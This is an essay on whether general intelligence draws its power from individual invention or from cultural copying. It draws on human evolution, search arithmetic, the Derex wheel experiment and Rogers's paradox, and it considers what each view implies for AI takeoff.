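# Innovation generation or the spread of innovations: two models of intelligence and what they predict for AI

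## The two views and the question that divides them

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems in many different fields, including ones that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and several companies are trying to build machines that have more of it than humans. Researchers disagree about what makes it so powerful. The generation view holds that general intelligence is powerful mainly because it finds new ideas that work. The spread view holds that it is powerful mainly because many minds copy ideas, select the better ones and build on them. The debate developed largely in the study of human evolution. It matters for AI because the two views lead to different expectations of what a very capable machine could do by itself.

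### Why only one ape built a civilisation

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives whose lines split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, according to Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. The familiar claim that the two species share 98 or 99 percent of their DNA covers only the stretches that line up easily. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* reports that the true difference probably exceeds 10 percent when the regions that are harder to align are included. Neither percentage is much of a guide to differences between their minds, because it counts letters of DNA, and a handful of genes can have large effects. Yoo and colleagues point to several genes, found only in humans, that researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

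Still, only one of these relatives has built cities and spacecraft. An online reference entry, *general intelligence*, illustrates the gap between humans and other animals: bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

Oddly, human brains reached their present size long before the dramatic changes in civilisation. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) studied casts of the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls and found that brain size was already in the present-day range 300,000 years ago. The oldest of these people, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, had brains of around 1,400 millilitres, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). Yet *Trust and Cooperation*, a work on the evolution of human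 cooperation, dates the dramatic changes in the structure of civilisation to the last 10,000 years or so. So for about 97 percent of the time since Jebel Irhoud, people with modern-sized brains lived by foraging.

Defenders of the generation view can fairly argue that brain size isn't all that matters, and that the important wiring may have come late. Neubauer and colleagues also found that the brain gradually became rounder and less elongated, reaching its modern shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, about when archaeologists begin to see fully modern behaviour. But a skull cast shows the brain's outline, not its wiring. And even this late date only shortens the delay, because people whose brains matched ours in both size and shape still lived for some 25,000 years before the great changes began.

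### The case for each view

A mind could be general in either of two ways. It could be better at solving problems of any kind on its own, or it could be better at absorbing what its society already knows about them. Because a society knows about a great many problems, this would also look like all-round ability. The second account makes the long Stone Age easier to explain, because people could absorb a great deal but had much less to absorb. It also implies that a mind of this kind has no assured way of going beyond what its society knows. New concepts might depend on luck and arrive slowly, and a superhuman AI might start roughly where Stone Age people were, with a great capacity to learn but nobody ahead of it to learn from.

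The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the case for individual reasoning in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Almost every food except fruit is part of some other organism, and organisms evolve defences against being eaten, such as speed, armour and poison. Predators and grazers evolve counter-measures over many generations. Humans can use their intuitive theories of physics, biology and psychology to work out traps, weapons and ways of removing poisons within a single lifetime, while the organisms they eat can respond only by evolving. That gives humans an enormous advantage in any habitat, which would explain why they live in nearly all of them.

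Pinker borrows an example from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon had smoked an armadillo's burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others put their ears to the ground and followed the noise of the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first attempt. The story is weaker evidence of individual invention than it looks, because the hunter may have learned the technique from someone else.

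In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) applies the generation view to machines. Byrnes argues that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets with one unmodified brain design, though none of these resembles anything people had to do on the African savannah. Eight billion people share roughly that design, and any of them who wants to do industrial design can figure out how. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which some future AI design could share.

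On the spread view, it matters that a person who takes up industrial design has teachers, textbooks, software and colleagues. In *The cultural niche*, the anthropologists Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) base their version of this view on a case without such help. They ask the reader to imagine landing on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. To survive, you would need a parka sewn from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness; waterproof boots with a special double stitch; a snow house with an entrance tunnel that keeps the heat in; a stone lamp that burns seal fat; and a way to find and spear seals through their breathing holes. They think you could not work all this out in time.

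Two Arctic expeditions come close to this experiment. Sir John Franklin's expedition became stuck in the ice at King William Island in 1846, with two well-equipped ships, a large library and food for three years. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a millennium. Franklin's men had brains as good as the Netsilik's and about two years to work out how to survive, but all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to handle dogs, catch seals and sew clothes from animal skins, and his whole crew survived.

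The contrast shows that intelligence without local knowledge can fail badly, but it is weaker evidence about where that knowledge came from. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had weakened Franklin's men, so they were not at their most inventive. Somebody also had to be the first to use the double stitch. Boyd and colleagues accept this but think that such steps were usually small, often accidental, and well within the reach of ordinary people who started from a design that already worked.

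The two views disagree more sharply about understanding. If people succeed by reasoning about causes, at least those who devise a technique should know why it works, and they should pass on the explanation with it. If people succeed by copying successful neighbours, a technique can work well without anyone fully understanding why. Boyd and colleagues give an example from Fiji, where food taboos keep pregnant women from eating the marine species most likely to carry dangerous toxins. The women share the same taboos but give quite different explanations for them.

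The human brain stayed much the same while human abilities grew enormously. Both camps use this fact, which is partly why they talk past each other. Byrnes takes it as proof of how much the brain's design could do all along. To Boyd and colleagues, it suggests that the design was never the main cause, since something that stays constant cannot explain a change. Each inference is valid but limited. A fixed brain can explain why humans were able to build rockets at all, but not why they did so in the twentieth century.

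### What both sides accept

Neither side denies that the other's process is real and important. Pinker attributes the armadillo hunters' skills to reasoning, "some passed down from earlier generations, some improvised on the spot", and counts language as a great advantage because it carries know-how from one brain to another. Boyd and colleagues think it likely that the average human is smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success.

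The spread view depends on individual intelligence, because people must produce the variations and judge which are worth keeping. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, give individual learning and creativity a key role, but argue that a whole population applying rather weak intelligence over many generations produces better designs than any single genius could. A modelling study, *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, found that copying never became reliable in populations whose members knew too little, because nobody's behaviour was worth copying.

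Individual innovation in turn depends on what people learn from others. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticise "the myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that creativity comes from the inborn processing power of individuals. They add that culture makes individuals cleverer by giving them tools for thought, such as counting systems and fractions. This makes the two processes hard to separate by observation. For example, an engineer who solves a new problem alone got much of the ability to do so from other people.

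The word "mainly" remains in dispute, as does the order in which things happened. In *Harari vs. Henrich*, the philosopher Joseph Heath lays out the evolutionary versions of the two views. Human ancestors had so little time that four distinctive traits (intelligence, language, cooperation and culture) are unlikely to have evolved independently, so theorists look for one small change that led to the rest. The traditional account begins with intelligence and ends with culture. Henrich reverses this order, arguing that people first became unusually good at copying, and that bigger brains became an advantage later because there was more worth learning. Heath's main objection to the traditional order is that a large brain burns a lot of energy and makes childbirth dangerous, and it is unclear what a savannah forager gained in return. Pinker would answer that the forager gained food, above all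 meat, since catching animals takes more intelligence than gathering leaves. Heath prefers Henrich's order but admits that "none of this is settled science".

### Some terms, and how a language model learns

Writers on this subject use the same words for different things. An invention is a useful new idea or technique when someone first has it. It becomes an innovation when it has spread through a group, although Boyd and colleagues, like Henrich and Muthukrishna, also use "innovation" for the new idea itself. Social learning means learning from what others do, say or have made, rather than from trying things oneself. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out that real learning usually mixes the two. An apprentice who tries, fails and tries again while a master watches is doing both. Cumulative culture is knowledge that has grown over generations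 until no individual could have invented it alone, as with the Netsilik winter kit.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one AI system or project outgrows the rest of the world combined. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued at length about this possibility. "Human ability" can mean the ability of an educated person today, of a person picked at random from the last 300,000 years, or of humanity as a whole, and the spread view implies that these differ greatly.

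Large language models, which power today's chatbots and AI agents, learn in stages that resemble the two sides of the dispute. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers. The text is divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 percent and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens the model can continue almost any sort of text, and to do that well it has to have picked up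 much of what the writers knew. Developers later train the model by trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at each task, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. For computer code, the check may be whether the program passes its tests. Developers don't have to supply a solution as long as they have a way to recognise one. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

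Training on text is social learning on a scale no person could match. Training by reward is closer to learning by individual trial and error, though people still choose most of the tasks and the scoring, and the model starts with everything it learned from text. We therefore need to know which part of the training made a language model's new discovery possible before we can count it as evidence for either view.

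### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about generation and spread are often answering different questions: what set humans apart from other apes, what limits progress today, or what would give an AI an advantage. An answer to one does not carry over to the others, as a crude model shows. Suppose the pace at which a society's abilities grow depends on *G* × *S*, where *G* is how readily its members find new ideas and *S* is how well ideas pass between them. If either is zero, abilities do not grow. Whether *G* or *S* matters more depends on which two cases are being compared. *S* may have changed far more than *G* between chimpanzees and humans, but *G* could be what changes between humans and some future machine.

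Whether progress today is limited more by the generation of innovations or by their spread may depend on the problem. A farmer may have poor harvests because better seed, already used elsewhere, has not reached the area. But a doctor facing a disease that nobody can treat needs someone to develop a new treatment.

An anthropologist who is convinced by Franklin and Amundsen, and believes that copying made humans what they are, might well still think that better reasoning would give one AI an edge over another. Every leading model has already trained on much the same books, papers and code, so no model gains much on its rivals by absorbing them. An edge has to come from finding something that is not in them. The anthropologist can therefore answer "spread" about humans and other apes and "generation" about AI without contradiction. An engineer could hold the reverse, believing that superior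 reasoning raised humans above chimpanzees and that an AI's great advantage will be that its developers can give whatever one copy learns to a million others.

So the invention of rockets supports Byrnes's step from the human brain to a sharp local takeoff only if the inventing came mostly from what each brain could do, and would have gone nearly as well with far fewer brains and far less inherited knowledge. The spread view also has a gap when applied to AI. Franklin's men died because they lacked what the Netsilik knew, but an AI that has read most of what people have written down is not in their position.

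## How minds find new ideas

If an AI can gain an edge only by finding something its rivals have not read, it matters how a mind finds an idea nobody has had, and how much it helps to have more minds looking. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defends the generation view with a mathematical argument that begins with the number of forms a design can take.

### Why more guessers barely help

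In *everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization*, Wentworth points out that even a small footbridge has thousands of features its designer could change, down to the material of each rivet. If there are *n* of these features, which he calls dimensions, and each has *k* options, there are *k*ⁿ possible designs. With only two options for each of 100,000 features, there are far more designs than there are electrons in the universe. Someone who tested random designs one by one would never find a good one.

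Adding people to the search helps surprisingly little. Suppose that a design consists of yes-or-no choices, that only one combination works, and that a failed test rules out only the combination tested. A searcher who can test a million designs in a lifetime can get through every combination of about 20 choices, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. Ten billion people who each test a million designs, without repeating anyone else's, can test 10¹⁶ designs. This covers only about 53 choices, because 2⁵³ is about 9 × 10¹⁵. In general, *N* people who test *T* designs each can cover log₂ *N* + log₂ *T* choices, so doubling the population adds only one choice. Testing every combination of 100 choices would take the ten billion people more than 100 trillion lifetimes. Copying doesn't help, because nobody has a working design to copy until someone finds the right combination.

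The argument also depends on good designs being rare. If one design in a million works, a blind searcher will need about a million tests on average, whether there are 20 choices to make or 20,000. A reader of Wentworth's essay raised a similar objection, that engineers usually want a bridge that stands up, not the best possible one. Wentworth replied that the search is much the same in both cases but stops sooner when any sound bridge will do. This reply works if acceptable designs are nearly as rare as perfect ones. That is plausible for rockets, which one bad part can destroy, but less plausible for baskets.

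### When one step at a time is enough

Finding a good design takes far fewer tests when a test can show that the design has got slightly better. If the right answer to each of the same 53 choices improves the design, whatever the other answers are, a searcher can change one choice at a time and keep only the changes that help. A search that would have occupied ten billion people for a lifetime then takes 53 tests, which one person can run in an afternoon.

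Bacteria find food in much this way. *E. coli* swims in a random direction, continues if the food gets more concentrated, and otherwise tries another direction. Wentworth accepts that such a search can succeed wherever a path of small improvements leads to the goal. Eyes probably evolved along such a path. A partial eye gives a small advantage, so natural selection favours further changes in the same direction. Without that guidance, mutations could go in hundreds of thousands of directions at every step and would never produce an eye, however weak the competition was. Evolution can therefore produce a complicated design without anyone understanding it.

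Wentworth objects that stepwise search is slow. On a slope in a thousand dimensions, only one of the thousand perpendicular directions leads downhill, so a searcher who tries them one after another wastes about 99.9 percent of the effort. Two readers pointed out that a small change in every dimension at once would waste less, since in *n* dimensions about 1/√*n* of the effort would be useful instead of 1/*n*. Wentworth accepted the mathematics but thought it rarely applies, because testing a new bridge, for example, costs about the same however small the changes are. If one strut keeps failing, a designer who changes struts at random will alter hundreds of sound ones before reaching it.

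But this kind of waste grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and a large population can make up for it. A thousand people could each change a different strut, and whoever found the weak one could tell the rest. The improvement would then come almost entirely from the size of the population and from copying. Boyd and colleagues describe this kind of search when they say that technology results from small, often accidental steps.

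So a lot depends on how often improvements help only in combination. The table shows what happens to the 53 choices as they become more interdependent.

| How the choices pay off | Tests needed, at most | People needed, at a million tests each |
|---|---|---|
| Each by itself | 53 | 1 |
| In groups of up to ten | About 5,000 | 1 |
| In two halves | About 200 million | About 200 |
| Only all together | About 9 quadrillion | About 9 billion |

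The two middle rows assume that the searchers know which choices belong together, but usually they have to find that out. Suppose a device has a thousand yes-or-no features, and its next improvement requires several particular changes at once. There are about 500,000 ways to change two features, so one person with a million tests can try them all, but there are 166 million ways to change three. Ten billion people with a million tests each could try every combination of six changes, but not of seven. The larger population can therefore find improvements that need six simultaneous changes, while one person can be sure of finding only those that need up to two. The population also benefits because everyone can copy the result and start the next search from there. However, a single person who knew which ten features mattered could try all their combinations in 1,024 tests.

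How easily an idea can be tested also matters. Wentworth concedes that computers improve parts of chip designs by trying a huge number of variations, because a simulator can check each one with little effort. But someone first has to supply a simulator and a goal that stay accurate for every design the computer might try, and Wentworth thinks this takes understanding.

When someone suggested that people might owe their abilities more to culture than to any general intelligence of their own, Wentworth replied that the right thing to study may well be a whole society. The same arithmetic would then apply to the society, which could not have progressed as efficiently as it has only by trying things blindly and spreading the tricks that work. This argument is right about blind guessing, and it rules out the crudest version of the spread view. It is less convincing about stepwise search by millions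 of people who share their results, which can achieve a lot as long as each step brings some benefit. It also leaves open what else a society does to find new ideas, and whether people are born with that ability or learn it from one another.

### How brains shorten the search

Wentworth thinks that people search efficiently by breaking a complicated system into parts that hardly affect one another and working out how the parts interact. For example, an engineer who can see which strut will fail first doesn't need to test the others. *Science in a High-Dimensional World* imagines scientists who are the first to study what determines how fast a sled slides down a hill. As far as they know, billions of things could matter, including the phase of the moon and any curses on the sled. They standardise their equipment until the sled reaches the same speed every time, and find that they have to control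 only about a dozen things. This rules out nearly everything else, because whatever varied freely between the runs can't have made much difference. Something that happened to stay constant, such as air pressure, could still matter. If each of twelve factors had two settings, there would be 4,096 combinations left to try.

This works only because a small set of factors usually determines an outcome, which Wentworth regards as the central finding of all science. The finding about the sled is also easy to pass on. Once one person has discovered it, everyone who hears about it can search better, because they never have to check the moon for themselves.

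Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), an imaginary argument between two observers who have watched evolution but have never seen a mind. The sceptic can't see how a brain could design anything quickly, when evolution needs millions of real-world tests to find out whether a mutation is any good. The believer answers that abstraction "lets you know about parts of the search space you haven't actually searched". The space is compressible, meaning a short rule can stand in for a long list of test results. For example, someone who knows that triangles keep a frame rigid can dismiss many frames without building them. The believer also expects complex machines to come from thousands of brains building on each other's efforts, so the argument isn't purely a defence of lone genius.

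One of Wentworth's readers argued that people found such rules by trial and error too. A home cook who picks a promising dish relies on friends, restaurants and cookbooks, which draw on millennia of experiments. Wentworth granted that chance plays a part at every level, but argued that people can do better by switching between two kinds of search. In a maze, they can look for a path or for an unbroken line of wall, which rules out every path across it. Mathematicians similarly alternate between trying to prove a statement and looking for a counterexample. This explains how one person can search well, but the cook still relies on knowledge that other people accumulated.

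The same question applies to Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko had rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets for a war game, and further rules for revising its rules. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and changed it to investigate cases close to the extremes. It became champion of the game Traveller without having played a human before, but then it stopped improving, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people search quickly. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which had led Lenat to turn to Cyc, an attempt to give a computer a vast stock of everyday knowledge. We can't tell from this one case whether Eurisko lacked an ability or just didn't know enough.

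Pinker would stress the ability to reason about causes. "The cognitive niche", a phrase he adopted from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, means surviving by such reasoning. Someone who designs a trap has to imagine what an absent animal will do and how a rope or a pit will then behave, and can therefore discard most bad designs before building any.

The psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, narrow this down to technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who wants to cut a tomato recalls a principle (a hard, sharp, thin thing goes through a softer one), looks for an object with those properties, and imagines the action before doing it. They can later use the same principle to choose a saw for a wooden board. Osiurak and Reynaud accept that nobody could alone acquire all the knowledge needed to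 survive in a given habitat, but they argue that everyone is clever enough to acquire any single piece of it. On their account, imitation and innovation both depend on technical reasoning, because people need to understand a technique to copy it properly or improve it.

### The wheel that improved

If technology improves because people reason about it, their understanding should grow as the technology gets better. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in an experiment published in 2019. They gave French students a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible arrangements. Placing the weights close to the axle makes the wheel easier to spin, while a suitably off-centre arrangement gives it a better start. The fastest wheels are a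 compromise between these two effects.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and the next student in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and how fast they had gone. On their last attempts, the first students averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre. By the end of the chain the average was 145.7, or just under 25 seconds. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains had closed around 70 percent of the gap. After their attempts, the students also looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which of each pair would be faster. Their understanding did not improve along the chain as the wheels did. The first students scored 4.60 on average and the fifth 4.47, where guessing would have given 3.33.

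Derex and colleagues ran another 14 chains in which students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, and another 32 received one that covered a single factor. Those 32 tended to understand the factor their theory covered better and the other one worse, apparently because they no longer tried the sort of wheel they could have learned about the other from.

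This is good evidence that a device can improve without growing understanding, as the spread view predicts, but much weaker evidence that understanding doesn't matter. A chain had only 25 attempts, about 0.1% of the number of possible arrangements, and the students didn't choose them at random. They favoured arrangements that were balanced or had a good start, and Derex and colleagues say these intuitions certainly sped up the process. Scores were also above chance from the beginning. A modest, constant level of understanding may have made each student's attempts worth copying.

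The two sides should also disagree about how far results from the wheel experiment generalize. Derex and colleagues chose a problem with only two underlying factors and consider it a conservative test, because people who can't understand such a simple device are unlikely to understand a bow. But Wentworth's argument is about problems with many dimensions, and it implies that stepwise search should do well on a simple wheel. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether understanding becomes necessary as devices get more complicated.

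Osiurak and Reynaud's team raised a more specific objection in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. One of the three answers students could choose, that there was no difference between two wheels, was always wrong. A student who expected all three answers to be correct equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time. That would have lowered scores all along the chain, which would not have eliminated a rise but would have made a small one harder to detect. The team built its own wheel and used two new 24-question tests without the misleading option. It also added a control group that had no experience with the wheel. This time, both understanding and speed rose along the chains.

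The replication removes the best evidence that understanding doesn't improve along a chain, but it doesn't show that better understanding leads to better wheels. Students late in a chain see better wheels, and may learn from them what makes a wheel fast. To find out which comes first, researchers could teach some students the correct physics before they start and see whether the wheels in their chains improve faster. The closest test so far was the chains in which students passed on written theories, but most of those theories were incomplete or irrelevant.

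### What people know before they start

The students had never seen this device, but they had expectations about weights and balance. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) examines what happens without such expectations. Semantic knowledge is knowledge of what things are like and what they are usually used for, such as knowing that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind. It doesn't require knowing why a sharp stone cuts.

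One computer model simulates 100 individuals, who start with six basic items and try to make new ones by combining up to three at a time. A few combinations work, and their products can serve as ingredients for later inventions. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 285 with ten items to 176,850 with a hundred. In some populations, individuals can copy a recipe from the most successful member, but only if they already have the ingredients. In some, they can also learn which items play similar roles. A small neural network represents each item as a list of numbers and adjusts the lists so that items which appear in similar successful recipes end up close together. If red paint works on a log, an individual will be more likely to try blue paint. Successful individuals have more offspring, who inherit this knowledge of which items are similar but have to start again with the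 six basic items.

Yaman and colleagues switched copying and semantic knowledge on and off to see what each contributed. Populations with neither soon stopped making progress. Copying alone helped a lot at first, but progress levelled off as the number of possible combinations grew. Semantic knowledge alone helped about as much, but progress levelled off because every individual had to rediscover each intermediate step. Populations with both abilities found roughly twice as many different items as those with copying alone. Copying gave individuals more successful recipes to learn from, and what they learned improved their next guesses.

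These results depend on how the researchers built the model, so they also ran an experiment with 1,243 people. Participants started with six items and had about ten minutes to discover up to 178 more. Half saw pictures of real things, such as a stone or a branch, and the others saw abstract symbols, but the same combinations worked for everyone. About a third worked alone, and the rest were in groups of six and could look up how other members had made things.

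Groups that saw pictures discovered an estimated 70 percent more different items than groups that saw symbols. People who worked alone with pictures made around 40 percent more discoveries than a program that combined items at random, while those who worked alone with symbols did no better than the program. Groups with symbols found about as many different items as groups of random programs did, even though their members could copy one another. Copying another member's recipe could raise an individual's score, but it added nothing new to the group's collection. As in the model, the advantage of pictures was larger in groups that copied more. However, the groups chose how much to copy, so some other difference between them may explain the pattern.

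Yaman and colleagues conclude that human innovation is efficient mainly because of knowledge that cultures have accumulated, rather than general intelligence or reasoning alone. The participants who saw symbols were presumably just as intelligent as those who saw pictures, but their intelligence helped them little. However, a symbol has no sharp edge or weight, so nobody can work out what it would do to a log. Replacing the pictures removed the material for Pinker's kind of reasoning as well as the learned associations, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the participants who saw pictures were using.

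Evidence from brain damage suggests that technical reasoning is at least partly separate from knowledge of what tools are for. Osiurak and Reynaud point to semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are. Some patients no longer know what a familiar tool is for but can still use tools fairly well. A patient holding a tool can see and feel how it behaves, whereas someone choosing between pictures on a screen has to rely more on memory. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that their task left little room for technical reasoning because nobody handled real objects.

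The study offers one answer to Wentworth's question about what a society does besides blind trial. A society maintains knowledge about what goes with what, which makes its members' guesses better than chance. This answer fits neither simple view well. People with ordinary knowledge did better than the random variation that models of cultural evolution often assume, but much of the knowledge that guides an individual's inventions comes from other people.

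A language model can absorb such knowledge from text. Yaman and colleagues compared the associations that their simulated individuals had learned with those in Sentence-BERT, a language model. The similarities between items matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65, although the simulated individuals had learned only from recipes that worked. This also shows a limitation of the task, since common sense was bound to help with recipes that largely follow it. When the right answer is counterintuitive, the same knowledge may steer people away from it, much as a partial theory kept the students in the wheel experiment from trying half the useful wheels.

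## How copying works and when it pays

Copying spares people the trouble and risk of finding things out for themselves. For example, they can learn which mushrooms are edible by watching what others eat. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this advantage alone isn't enough to explain why natural selection made humans so dependent on culture, although many scholars had assumed it was.

### Rogers's paradox

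Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment changes now and then. Some snerdwumps are learners, who find out for themselves what currently works. This takes time and exposes them to danger. The others are copiers, who do whatever a random member of the previous generation did. Offspring inherit their parents' way of learning, so whichever way leads to more offspring becomes more common.

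The following example uses the simplified version of the model in *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution. Suppose only one plant on an island is nourishing. Eating it is worth 1 unit, and eating any other is worth nothing. In each generation there is a 20 percent chance that a different plant becomes the nourishing one. Learners always find the nourishing plant but use up half a unit searching, so they end up with 0.5 units, while copiers use up nothing.

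The first copier does very well. Everyone it could copy ate the right plant a generation ago, and there is an 80 percent chance that this plant is still the right one, so the copier gains 0.8 on average. Copying therefore spreads. But as copiers multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, who copied others before them. Each chain goes back to a learner who tested the plants, and the longer the chain is, the more likely it is that the good plant has changed since. If a fraction *p* of the population copies and the good plant changes with probability *u* in each generation, a copier gains on average

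(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

| Share of copiers | Gain of a learner | Gain of a copier | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Copying spreads until 75 percent of the population are copiers, because at that point copiers and learners do equally well. Everyone then gains 0.5, the same as before copying existed, a result later writers call Rogers's paradox. Copiers avoid the search, but they eat the right plant only half the time. The population would be better off if copying stopped at around 50 percent, but at that point a copier still does better than a learner, so copying continues to spread. Boyd and colleagues compare copying to free riding, since copiers use information without producing any.

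The final average depends only on how well individuals learn for themselves. If the search for the right plant used up 0.3 units instead of 0.5, everyone would end up with 0.7, including the copiers. In Rogers's full model, copying can use up units too, but reducing that amount only increases the number of copiers. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, added geography to the model and found that copying can spread even while it lowers the population's average.

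This result is a problem for both views, even though it seems to favour the generation view. Supporters of the cognitive niche argue that copying makes reasoning more valuable, because a discovery takes less effort per user when more people use it. Boyd and colleagues reply that this same saving leaves Rogers's population no better off. Rogers himself concluded that his model must be missing whatever makes culture useful, since people live in places where they couldn't survive without it. He listed four possible omissions. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to serve as examples, copiers have no preference for useful behaviour, nobody improves what they copy, and nobody decides when to copy and when to learn.

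### Checking and improving

The simplest solution is to let the same individual do both kinds of learning. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied individuals who copy first and search for themselves only if the copied behaviour doesn't work. On the island, the copied plant is right 80 percent of the time and yields the full unit. The other 20 percent of the time, the individual has to search and ends up with 0.5. The average is 0.9, and it stays there when everyone uses this strategy, because everyone ends up eating the right plant and is worth copying.

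Copying has a larger advantage when individual learning is unreliable. In *Model 18*'s standard example, a search succeeds only half the time, and the environment stays the same from one generation to the next 90 percent of the time. If everyone learns individually, 50 percent behave correctly. If everyone copies and checks instead, the tutorial's equations give an average of about 91 percent, because people keep the behavior they copied from the previous generation if it works and search only if it doesn't.

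Enquist and colleagues found that copying a behaviour and then checking whether it works always beats pure copying and usually beats learning alone. Once this strategy is common, the others can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is very changeable, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does. But the strategy depends on individuals noticing when a copied behaviour has failed, which is much harder when eating the wrong plant harms them ten years later than when it leaves them hungry.

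Individuals can also choose between learning for themselves and copying. Boyd and colleagues give the example of a hunter who happens to see, just after a thaw, how the colour and texture of ice relate to its strength. This hunter can learn the lesson easily, but most others never get such a clear view and do better to copy. Boyd and colleagues' models show that natural selection can then produce a population in which most people copy most of the time and average fitness still rises, because people learn for themselves mainly when it is easy.

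Copying also helps when people improve what they copy. If bow-makers couldn't copy, each would have to start from scratch, and their improvements would be lost when they died. A maker who starts with a fairly good bow can make small changes to it, and about half of them will help even if they are chosen at random. Boyd and colleagues describe how the kayak keel developed this way in West Greenland. When guns arrived there, Inuit hunters couldn't use them at sea because their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter called Jens Reimer fastened a half-submerged board to the stern, in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly, hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment, and then discovered that the hidden boards let them shoot. Hunters refined the design over the next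 50 years. Copying and accident both contributed to the keel, but so did Reimer's deliberate search for a solution to a problem he had identified.

*Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) offers an explanation for why so few animals accumulate copied skills like this. Many animals learn socially in a weak sense. For example, a young monkey that follows its mother ends up near the same foods and learns to eat them by itself. It has to start from the beginning, so any improvement another monkey made is lost. Only an animal that learns new behaviour by watching can build on another's improvements.

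Boyd and Richerson's model shows why this ability may have trouble getting started. Suppose one individual in 20 can learn a certain skill alone, and the environment changes once in 100 generations on average. The first imitator, watching one random neighbour, has only a 5 percent chance of seeing the skill. But if everyone imitates, and those who see nothing useful try to learn the skill alone, it spreads over the generations until, on average, 84 percent have it. Imitation is therefore about 17 times as valuable when it is common as when it is rare. If it also requires a change to the brain that reduces fitness in other ways, natural selection may never favour the first imitators, even if imitation would greatly benefit their descendants once it became common.

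Boyd and Richerson suggest that the ability to imitate began as a side effect of something else, such as understanding other individuals' goals. They don't think intelligent animals automatically have it. Cebus monkeys are among the cleverest animals and live in groups, where they have plenty of chances to watch one another, but laboratory tests had found no sign that they learn by observation.

### The copying tournament

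Mathematical models can compare only a few simple strategies. To test many more, Luke Rendell's team held a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries (Rendell 2010, *Why Copy Others?*). Each entry was a set of rules for simulated individuals in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed at random over time.

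In each round, an individual could make one of three moves:

- Innovate: learn a random new behaviour and exactly what it pays.
- Observe: see what one or more others are doing and roughly what it pays, with some risk of error.
- Exploit: perform a known behaviour and collect the payoff.

Individuals therefore earned nothing in any round they spent on either kind of learning. They had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the offspring that replaced the dead. The offspring usually used their parent's rules. An entry's score was the share of the population using it during the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

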